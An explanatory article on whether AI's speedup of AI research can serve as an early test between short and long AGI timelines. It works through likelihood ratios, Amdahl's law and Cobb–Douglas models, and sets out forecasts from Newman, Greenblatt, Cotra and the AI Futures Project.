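# AI speedup of AI research as an early test between short and long AGI timelines

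## Why forecasters look for an early observation that separates their views

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will exist. Forecasters mostly give a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist, though a full forecast spreads probability over many years. These forecasts vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, describes credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, who expected AGI within one to four years. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

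Differing definitions account for some of this spread, as the two survey answers suggest, but Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers with the same training and data can reach very different forecasts. Forecasters with short timelines expect AGI within about five years, while those with long timelines expect it to take well over a decade. Many others fall in between or divide their probability among all the possibilities. Governments and companies would prepare differently for a short timeline than for a long one, so they would like to know which is right without waiting to see when AGI arrives.

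### The same benchmarks, different dates

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score AI systems. Forecasting next year's scores mostly means extending trends that both sides accept. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and performance has risen with it fairly regularly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 answered about 44% of questions correctly in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the 90% or so that human experts reach. Forecasters can expect similar gains on the next test without believing that AGI is near. According to Sarma and colleagues, both camps expect further gains on benchmarks but disagree about whether those gains will carry over to unfamiliar kinds of work.

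Forecasters who argue for short timelines often start from a benchmark of AI research tasks and project when AI will master it. They then list what still separates the benchmark from a researcher's job: longer tasks, vaguer feedback, much larger codebases, and the need to work cheaply and quickly. Finally, they estimate how long AI will take to close each gap. A long-timeline forecaster can accept the projection but reject this last estimate, for which there is very little data. The usual reason is that the gaps consist of abilities nobody has yet managed to measure, such as a sense of which problems matter. Companies improve what they can score, so progress on benchmarks would overstate progress on these abilities. Two forecasters who disagree in this way may predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

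### How far an observation should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other. With E for the event, S for the short-timeline view and L for the long-timeline view:

likelihood ratio = P(E | S) ÷ P(E | L)

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

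odds of S against L after E = odds before E × likelihood ratio

A forecaster who considers only these two views might give the short one a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Event in the coming year | Probability on the short view | Probability on the long view | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the short view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a new benchmark | 90% | 90% | 1 | 25% |
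| AI's speedup of AI research reaches a set level | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |
| The speedup stays below that level | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 14% |

Passing the benchmark leaves this forecaster at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. It wouldn't change any other forecaster's probability either, because it multiplies the odds by one. The speedup would raise this forecaster's odds to even, and its absence would halve the original odds to 1 to 6.

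A correct prediction is therefore weak support by itself. If a short-timeline forecaster correctly predicts a result, it favours the short view only if long-timeline forecasters thought it less likely. That is hard to establish afterwards unless both sides wrote down their probabilities beforehand.

### What makes an observation useful

An observation must meet three conditions to help forecasters decide between short and long timelines. The two sides must give it clearly different probabilities, or its likelihood ratio will be close to one. It must come well before AGI, while there is still time to act. And people outside the AI companies must be able to measure it, or the companies will be judging their own claims.

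These requirements are in tension. In an online discussion in January 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress, asked the sceptic Thane Ruthenis to name an AI achievement that would bring their views closer together. Ruthenis chose the invention of a new field of science, arguing that AI could fake anything less by fitting stored solutions to new problems. Such an invention would separate the views, but Kokotajlo objected that by then there would probably be little time left to do anything about it. Lesser achievements come sooner, but a sceptic can more easily explain them away.

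Ruthenis also noticed that the two sides would have to wait different lengths of time for strong evidence. If AI agents began to displace experienced software engineers in large numbers, that would immediately count against the sceptical position, while each year without such displacement would support it only a little.

### Why AI research became the candidate

Short timelines usually depend on AI helping to build its successor, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, shows how much a forecast can depend on this speedup. It starts from the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It extends the horizon's past growth until AI could take over all coding, then moves that date later if growth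 in computing power or staff slows, and earlier to the extent that AI speeds up the research. The group's median date for full coding automation became roughly three to five years later, mostly because the group revised how it models AI's contribution to research. Forecasters have an obvious reason to try to measure the speedup, since different assumptions about it can shift a forecast by years without any new evidence.

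Sarma and colleagues similarly regard the degree to which AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, forecasters would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. They caution that AI companies hold the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be far less reliable. They also caution that automation may rise without speeding up progress, if research is becoming harder and the extra help only maintains the existing pace. A forecaster with long timelines could expect that much automation too, so the speed of progress is a better test than the share of work AI does.

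### Newman's indicators

The software engineer Steve Newman proposed AI's speedup of AI research as a test in January 2025. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs, and wrote two scenarios. In the slow one, AI has not overturned the general order of things by 2035. Benchmark results keep improving, and AI speeds up researchers' search for the next breakthrough, but only by a factor of two. In the fast scenario, AI tools make AI developers more productive, and the gains compound. Newman still found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

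Comparing the two, he concluded that the extent to which AI accelerates AI research was probably the most important question. He doubted, however, that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see the answer, and so drew up a list of signs that the public could watch:

- reasoning that becomes reliable and extends beyond mathematics and code;
- AI that can handle a job whose materials lie scattered around a company, such as planning a marketing campaign;
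- fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery;
- wide use of agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision;
- users who find it worthwhile to hand over longer and longer tasks;
- adoption beyond enthusiasts;
- a larger model that advances on many fronts at once;
- spending on data centres that keeps growing geometrically;
- about one fundamental breakthrough a year, for instance in continuous learning.

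Newman expected that if AGI were only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

The signs on the list are fairly easy to observe but less useful for separating the views. Spending on data centres is easy to follow, but Sarma and colleagues point out that firms may invest simply because they fear falling behind a rival. Adoption is also an imperfect sign, as Newman acknowledged, because regulation and inertia can hold it back even while AI advances quickly. Most of the signs are proxies for the quantity he would rather have observed.

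Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pressed Newman on that quantity in the comments. Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they all worked ten times faster without it, or 25% with some extra time for staff to adopt the tools. He suspected that such a speedup would barely change Newman's view of AGI by 2030, because the post put so much weight on breakthroughs. Newman replied that it would change his view, since a tenfold gain would require something pretty close to AGI. He reasoned that AI would have to take over at least 90% of what researchers do, and that the last part of that work would require taste and unwritten know-how.

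Greenblatt thought less would be enough. A company could move its people to the kinds of research where AI helps most. For example, if two lines of work were equally promising and AI made one thirty times faster but didn't speed up the other, everyone could switch to the first. Nearly free engineering labor might also speed up research a lot. Greenblatt asked Newman to picture unlimited junior hires who work around the clock at ten times human speed, writing software, monitoring experiments and debugging. Newman doubted that anyone could assign and check so much work. In 35 years as a software engineer, he had never been the sole technical lead of a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone. But he had no experience inside an AI company and said he would partly defer to people familiar with one.

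Neither Greenblatt nor Newman disputed that the speedup mattered. They disagreed about how capable AI must be to produce it, which affects whether the observation would come early enough. If Greenblatt is right, a tenfold speedup could appear while AI is still well short of AGI, and would serve as a warning. If Newman is right, it would arrive at almost the same time as AGI, and forecasters would have to rely on much smaller speedups. Those are harder to measure, and even Newman's slow scenario allows for a doubling.

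### Two milestones on the way

Later forecasts of AI's part in AI research refer to two milestones from the AI Futures Project. One is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI could reach this point while still being worse than people at some coding tasks.

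Besides coding, research requires choosing a direction, deciding which experiments deserve computing power and interpreting the results, a skill called research taste. The Superhuman AI Researcher has this skill too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a much higher bar, partly because that human team is better than any company's actual staff. In the AI Futures Project's model, the time between the milestones depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

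Neither milestone is AGI in the broad sense, since an AI could reach both and still be poor at work unrelated to AI research, and this makes them useful intermediate targets. But both depend on a choice that no company is likely to carry out as an experiment, so forecasters need a measurable quantity that rises as AI approaches them. They first used the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why forecasts based on it differed so much. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does, and forecasters who disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards can get very different dates from the same data. Lifland and colleagues came to prefer an estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, because they were less uncertain about the value it would have at the milestone,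 though they concede that the time horizon is easier to measure.

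## How faster coding translates into faster AI progress

Lifland and colleagues came to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up software engineers, but this covers only one stage of AI research. Researchers also do work other than coding, they need computing power to test their ideas, and AI progress comes partly from larger training runs that depend little on new ideas. If AI makes a company's engineers code ten times faster, its models might improve only about 25% faster as a result. People describe both figures, and several in between, as AI's speedup of AI research.

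### Five quantities behind one word

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Task speedup | How much faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without it |
| Coding uplift | How much AI assistance speeds up software engineering as a whole at an AI company |
| Labour uplift | How many times faster all research staff would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it |
| Faster software progress | How many times faster algorithms and training methods improve, giving more capability from the same computing power |
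| AI-attributable acceleration | How many times faster overall AI progress runs than before because of AI assistance |

Task speedup is the easiest to measure. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI evaluation organisation METR, participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Each person used a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because the pilot compared two models on one task, it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or how much of a researcher's week such tasks take up.

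A dispute in April 2026 may have arisen because the two sides were measuring productivity differently. Anthropic had reported that staff put their productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model at about 4x, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calculated that a labour uplift of about 5x would be enough. The two estimates conflict only if Anthropic's staff meant labour uplift. If they meant the gain on tasks for which they use AI, their 4x could correspond to a much smaller labour uplift, and the estimates would be in different units. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't explained which it meant.

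### From coding to research labour

Suppose coding takes up a share c of research staff's working time, and AI makes it k times faster. The other work still takes 1 − c, while coding shrinks to c/k. The same research then takes (1 − c) + c/k of the original time, so:

labour uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run in parallel.

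| Coding's share of the work | Coding 4x faster | Coding 10x faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 70% | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.3x |
| 90% | 3.1x | 5.3x | 10x |

When coding makes up half the work, speeding it up 10x instead of 4x saves little extra time overall, because most of the remaining time goes to other tasks. Newman used the same reasoning when he told Greenblatt that a tenfold gain would require AI to take over at least 90% of what researchers do.

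The law also explains why average task speedups overstate coding uplift. If AI makes half of an engineer's coding ten times faster and the other half only 1.2 times faster, the average of the two speedups is 5.6x. But the slow half still takes more than 40% of the original total time, so coding as a whole speeds up by only 2.1x.

Amdahl's law holds exactly only if research continues to need coding and other work in the same proportions. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other. For example, a researcher who can't tell which of ten ideas is best might have AI write code to test all ten, using extra code in place of judgement. Perfect substitutes are the extreme case, as in Greenblatt's example of two equally promising lines of research, where everyone moves to the one that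 AI makes thirty times faster.

The Cobb–Douglas form lies between the extremes, with research output proportional to code^c × other work^(1−c). Staff then keep dividing their time as before but produce k times as much code, so the labour uplift is k^c. If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, the labour uplift is 1.8x in fixed proportions, 3.2x under Cobb–Douglas and 10x if coding and other work are perfect substitutes. The choice of form matters much less for small gains. If coding becomes 10% faster, the labour uplift is about 1.05x both in fixed proportions and under Cobb–Douglas, and 1.1x with perfect substitutes.

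In the Cobb–Douglas case, a company could accurately report four different speedups. Its engineers code ten times faster, it could do last year's mix of work 1.8 times as fast, and its labour uplift is 3.2x. Without AI, repeating last week's work would take five and a half weeks, because the company now produces a lot of code that it would never have written by hand. Greenblatt calls this last measure "current work acceleration" and distinguishes it from labour uplift. It overstates the speedup because staff choose their work knowing that AI makes some of it faster.

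The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, is that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, rather than ten times as productive, as the share might suggest. The post's reasoning is that AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that this seemed to imply a steep drop in standards, since developers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they commit. But extra code can work well and still add little, for example if it draws a chart that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make.

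### Ten times the speed and ten times the staff

Labour uplift compares AI assistance with having faster people, and Greenblatt separately compares it with having more people. He asks how many times more staff a company would need to do as well without AI, if the new staff had the same skills and knowledge as the current ones. Multiplying the number of staff helps much less than multiplying their speed by the same factor. Unlike one person working ten times faster, ten people have to divide the work, keep each other informed and avoid duplicating effort, and some have to wait for others to finish earlier steps.

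Ten times the staff usually produces less than ten times the output, and how much less depends on the work. If each doubling of staff raised output by 50%, a company with ten times the staff would achieve as much as its original staff working 3.8 times faster. So when someone says AI is like having nine extra colleagues, the labour uplift might be nearer 4x than 10x.

A company can run many copies of an AI model, and each may write code faster than a person, but neither advantage makes an experiment finish sooner. If a training run takes a day, researchers who think ten times faster can do more thinking while they wait. They can plan better experiments and catch more errors beforehand, but beyond some point they need more computing power.

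### From research labour to software progress

Greenblatt represents this dependence with another Cobb–Douglas formula, in which both inputs are multiples of what they would have been without AI assistance:

speed of software progress = labour uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents sum to one because he assumes that staff working X times faster, with X times the experiment compute, would make progress X times faster. If compute stays on its earlier path, the second term equals one. A 4x labour uplift then speeds up software progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

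The exponents are his judgement. He regards 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute as somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, so a 4x labour uplift could speed up software progress by 1.5x to 2.6x.

Spending shares give a rough check on the exponent for labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. An exponent of one third for labour would be well below Greenblatt's, and a 4x labour uplift would then speed up software progress by only 1.6x. The check is rough because AI companies don't publish how they split their research budgets, and if a company misjudges what its researchers need, its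 spending shares won't match the exponents.

The larger uncertainty is whether labour can replace experiment compute at all. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint if cognitive labour became abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. If they are right, the Cobb–Douglas formula overestimates the progress from large increases in labour, because it sets no limit on what labour can achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

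Stronger complementarity would impose one. Economists measure how readily inputs replace each other by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for fixed proportions and one for Cobb–Douglas. At one half, with the same weights as before, the formula becomes:

speed of software progress = 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/labour uplift)

A tenfold labour uplift would then double the speed of software progress, and no labour uplift could raise it beyond 2.2x. Under Cobb–Douglas, a tenfold uplift would raise it to 3.5x. Greenblatt thinks Cobb–Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to estimate the substitution between labour and compute from changes in their relative prices was inconclusive. As an easy way to learn more, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers,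 with twice the compute, and with both.

### From software progress to overall progress

Effective compute, the usual yardstick for overall progress, is training compute multiplied by the gains from software. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If software normally supplies a share s of the growth, and AI makes software progress g times as fast while training compute grows as before, then:

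overall speed = s × g + (1 − s)

Greenblatt assumes that software supplies about two thirds of normal AI progress. A 4x labour uplift, which by his rounding makes software progress 2.15 times as fast, then makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. If software supplies a share s of normal progress, overall progress doubles when software progress runs g = 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 2.5 times as fast if the share is two thirds, and three times as fast if it is half.

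Published growth rates imply a somewhat lower share for software than Greenblatt's. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year, and estimates of software progress from threefold a year for the initial stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. If compute grows 4.5-fold, software's share is between 42% and 60%, and software would have to improve 2.7 to 3.4 times as fast to double overall progress. The share could be two thirds if training compute has recently grown more slowly, say threefold a year, while software improved tenfold.

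The formula also treats software gains as independent of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a company that discovers improvements faster may not get the full benefit until it has enough compute for larger runs.

For small changes, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along the chain. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If coding is half the work and the other elasticities take Greenblatt's values, making coding 1% faster raises the overall pace of AI progress by 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.67, or about 0.18%.

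Large changes have to be calculated with the full formulas. If AI makes coding ten times faster and research still needs coding and other work in the same proportions, labour uplift is 1.8x, software progress is 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.26 times as fast. If coding can partly replace other work, as in the Cobb–Douglas case, labour uplift is 3.2x and overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast. Forecasters could therefore agree on the coding speedup and still disagree by this much about overall progress.

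### Running the calculation backwards

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the opposite direction, from faster AI progress back to how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. She started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that by then this was mostly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

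Cotra first estimated that software progress would have to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. She widened this to 2 to 3 times because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it were uncertain. She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. Labour uplift therefore has to be the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x. The low end applies only if AI caused less than a full doubling, because doubling the speed of software progress makes overall progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, given the usual estimates of software's share. For a full doubling, the same method gives about 6x to 9x.

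Finally, Cotra allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Each improvement uses up some of the easier discoveries, so a company that moves faster reaches the hard ones sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to offset this, but only at the old pace. She thought the labour uplift might have to be about 10x after several months at the new pace. She called this estimate very uncertain, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

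The exponent on labour makes the most difference to the result. The table shows the labour uplift that would double overall progress. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find, and it assumes that compute stays on its earlier path.

| Exponent on labour | Software supplies two thirds of normal growth | Software supplies half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.5 | 6.3x | 9x |
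| 0.3 | 21x | 39x |

Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8x, which is within the range of the middle rows. Anthropic's April estimate of 40x, ten times a reported 4x, is close to the 39x in the bottom row. The company may therefore have meant labour uplift after all, and given compute much more weight than Greenblatt does. An exponent of one third, which the spending figures suggest, would require 16x to 27x.

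Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find depends on how long the acceleration has lasted. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (staff and compute) has roughly tripled each year to sustain the normal pace of software progress. At 2.5 times that pace, effort would have to triple about every five months. If staff and compute kept growing at their earlier rates, AI would have to supply the difference. With Greenblatt's exponents, the labour uplift from AI would start at 5.3x, pass 10x after two and a half months and exceed 20x after six. Cotra's 10x is therefore reasonable for an acceleration that began recently, but the same assumptions give implausibly large figures for one that has lasted a year at full strength. In that case, either the acceleration built up gradually or something besides labour contributed.

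Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a large part of Anthropic's speedup came from experiment compute. When AI makes researchers faster, extra compute for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company has good reason to buy more. If compute rises in proportion to labour uplift, Greenblatt's formula requires only 2.5x of each to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. That is less than half the labour uplift required if compute stays on its previous trend. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration would then fall below 50%.

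Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But that total can include final training runs and service to customers as well as experiments. Cotra's estimate would be lower if experiment compute had risen above its earlier trend, but rapid growth in total spending over several years doesn't show that it did.

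Whether to credit AI with the extra compute depends on the purpose. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers faster, the resulting progress wouldn't have happened without AI. But anyone inferring labour uplift from the pace of progress has to subtract the effect of the compute first, or the estimate will be too high.

A doubled pace would also be evidence of which parts of research AI had sped up. Even if coding took no time, Amdahl's law would give the 5.3x labour uplift needed for a doubling only if coding had made up at least 81% of the work. If it had made up half, labour uplift could not exceed 2x, and overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. To reach a doubling without extra compute, AI would have to speed up other parts of research as well, such as designing experiments and interpreting results, or staff would have to find ways to do some of that work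 with quickly written code.

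## What each side predicted the speedup would be

Since early 2025, several forecasters who expect AGI soon have published figures for how large the speedup will be by specific dates, while those who expect AGI much later have published very few. The figures measure different things, from engineers' productivity to the overall pace of AI progress, so a 5x forecast for one measure can be more cautious than a 2x forecast for another.

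### The speedups in *AI 2027*

The most detailed early figures come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and gives an "AI R&D progress multiplier" at several points. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier measures the overall speed of software progress, so it accounts for the time that experiments take to run.

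In the scenario, OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. It can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs enough copies to equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times their normal speed. Software progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because research also depends on experiments and judgement. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario, estimated a 5x speedup for the same milestone and also estimated speedups for later ones.

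| Stage in the scenario | Date | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates much routine coding | Early 2026 | 1.5x |
| Latest version of the same AI | By January 2027 | 2x |
| Its successor, with some research taste | January 2027 | 3x |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4x to 5x |
| AI that does the best human researcher's job 30 times faster | August 2027 | 25x |
| AI far better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250x |
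| AI far better than people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000x |

The later dates depend heavily on the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people working without AI would probably need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the next milestone. With a speedup that rises from 5x to 25x along the way, their median estimate was less than four months.

AI 2027 assumes that software supplies about half of AI progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, 1.5x software progress makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and 3x, the scenario's figure for January 2027, doubles it. The forecasters were more confident in their figures for 2025 and 2026, which mostly continued existing trends, than in those for 2027, when AI's own contribution begins to accelerate those trends. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.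 They had picked 2027 as the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so a lower speedup in 2026 would count against the scenario more than against his actual forecast.

### How the scenario compared with events

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress through 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI's speedup of software research was behind. The scenario had implied a speedup of 1.9x by the end of 2026. Anthropic's technical staff had recently reported a median coding uplift of 2x, but the project expected a much lower gain for software research as a whole because experiments still needed compute.

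The shortfall came mainly from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it now estimated the speedup in late 2025 to be about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. It had made that assumption before METR published a trial in which AI slowed developers down. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and that the research speedup was still well behind most other measures.

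These grades are weaker evidence for the speedup than for revenue. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion, it was actually about $20 billion, and anyone can compare those numbers. For the speedup, the graders compared their own earlier estimate with their newer one.

### Smaller speedups before full coding automation

In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the new model, compares the two using Lifland's median settings. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The difference is a little over three years if the old model assumes the time horizon grows at a steady exponential rate instead of accelerating.

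Smaller early speedups were the largest cause, but they account for only about two of the five years. Three other changes each added about a year: slower projected growth in compute and staff, revised settings for the time horizon, and the inclusion of experiment compute, which the old model had ignored.

The two years came from two corrections. In the old model, a constant 2x speedup doubled the growth rate of software indefinitely, as if improvements never became harder to find. The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI on the way to the superhuman coder. An AI halfway to that milestone in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, received half the final speedup, also on a logarithmic scale, so a 5x speedup at the milestone meant about 2.2x at the halfway point. In the new model, less of the speedup comes by that point and more comes near the milestone. A programming error accounted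 for about half of this difference, and an optimistic choice of curve accounted for the rest.

The shape of that curve affects how informative an early measurement is. If most of the speedup comes shortly before full coding automation, a low speedup measured a few years earlier is nearly as likely on a short timeline as on a long one. Under the old curve, it would be much stronger evidence against a short timeline.

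After adjusting for what the model left out, Kokotajlo gave a median of 2030 for the Automated Coder and Lifland gave mid-2032. Kokotajlo added that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift than the time horizon if someone had measured uplift well every six months for the past few years.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues tried this in August 2026, using a mixture of surveys, trials and personal estimates. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated the amount above one. In their simplest model it doubles at a fixed interval:

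uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

The time until an Automated Coder is then:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

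Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, from a METR trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current uplift. The high end was an average of 4x from Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for research labour as a whole, which suggested a higher figure for coding alone.

The doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, this means the uplift above 1x doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was above the company's long-term capability trend, and then to five months to give weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's slower estimates. The group reached 20x by lowering the full AI Futures Model's result of 32x, which they thought a little high because a company can still use AI for coding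 tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Months remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
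| 2x | 12 months | 20x | 51 | November 2030 |

The doubling time can matter more than today's level. If the current uplift is 1.2x instead of 2x, AI provides a fifth of the benefit Kokotajlo assumed, and the date is one year later. If the doubling time is twelve months instead of five, the date is two and a half years later. This is because each halving of the uplift above 1x adds only one doubling time to the wait, whereas a longer doubling time lengthens every doubling in it.

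A single measurement therefore does little to distinguish short timelines from long ones. Suppose two forecasters agree that uplift is 2x, but one expects an Automated Coder in 21 months and the other in fifteen years. On this model, the second forecaster must assume a doubling time of about three and a half years. A year later, the first would expect an uplift of 6.3x and the second 2.2x, so even a fairly rough second measurement could distinguish them.

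Comparing two measurements also cancels some kinds of error. If staff always claim three times their true gain above 1x, the estimated speedup is wrong but the doubling time is right. Kokotajlo made a similar point about Anthropic's surveys, which show rapid growth unless the staff's exaggeration grew too. However, the doubling time depends heavily on the earlier, smaller figure. If the first survey had found 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two.

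The full model lets growth accelerate as AI nears the milestone. Using that model and their own adjustments, the three forecasters gave the following dates for an Automated Coder, assuming companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
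| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Extrapolations from revenue and from the time horizon gave similar dates to the one from uplift, which the group found encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Using this method, Lifland expected coding automation around 2030 but still left a 10% chance that it takes more than forty years.

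### Greenblatt's slower forecast

Greenblatt's timelines fall between the short and long views. In November 2025 he thought transformatively powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares his expectations with Anthropic's. Anthropic had told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

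Anthropic's leaders had predicted how much code AI would write, but Greenblatt knew of no company forecast of how much its research would speed up. He worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, mostly by compressing *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On this timeline, research engineers are 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, nearly 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, and AI automates their work almost completely in December. Greenblatt himself expected them to be only 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026. Both sets of figures forecast coding uplift, measured across an engineer's whole job, including design and meetings.

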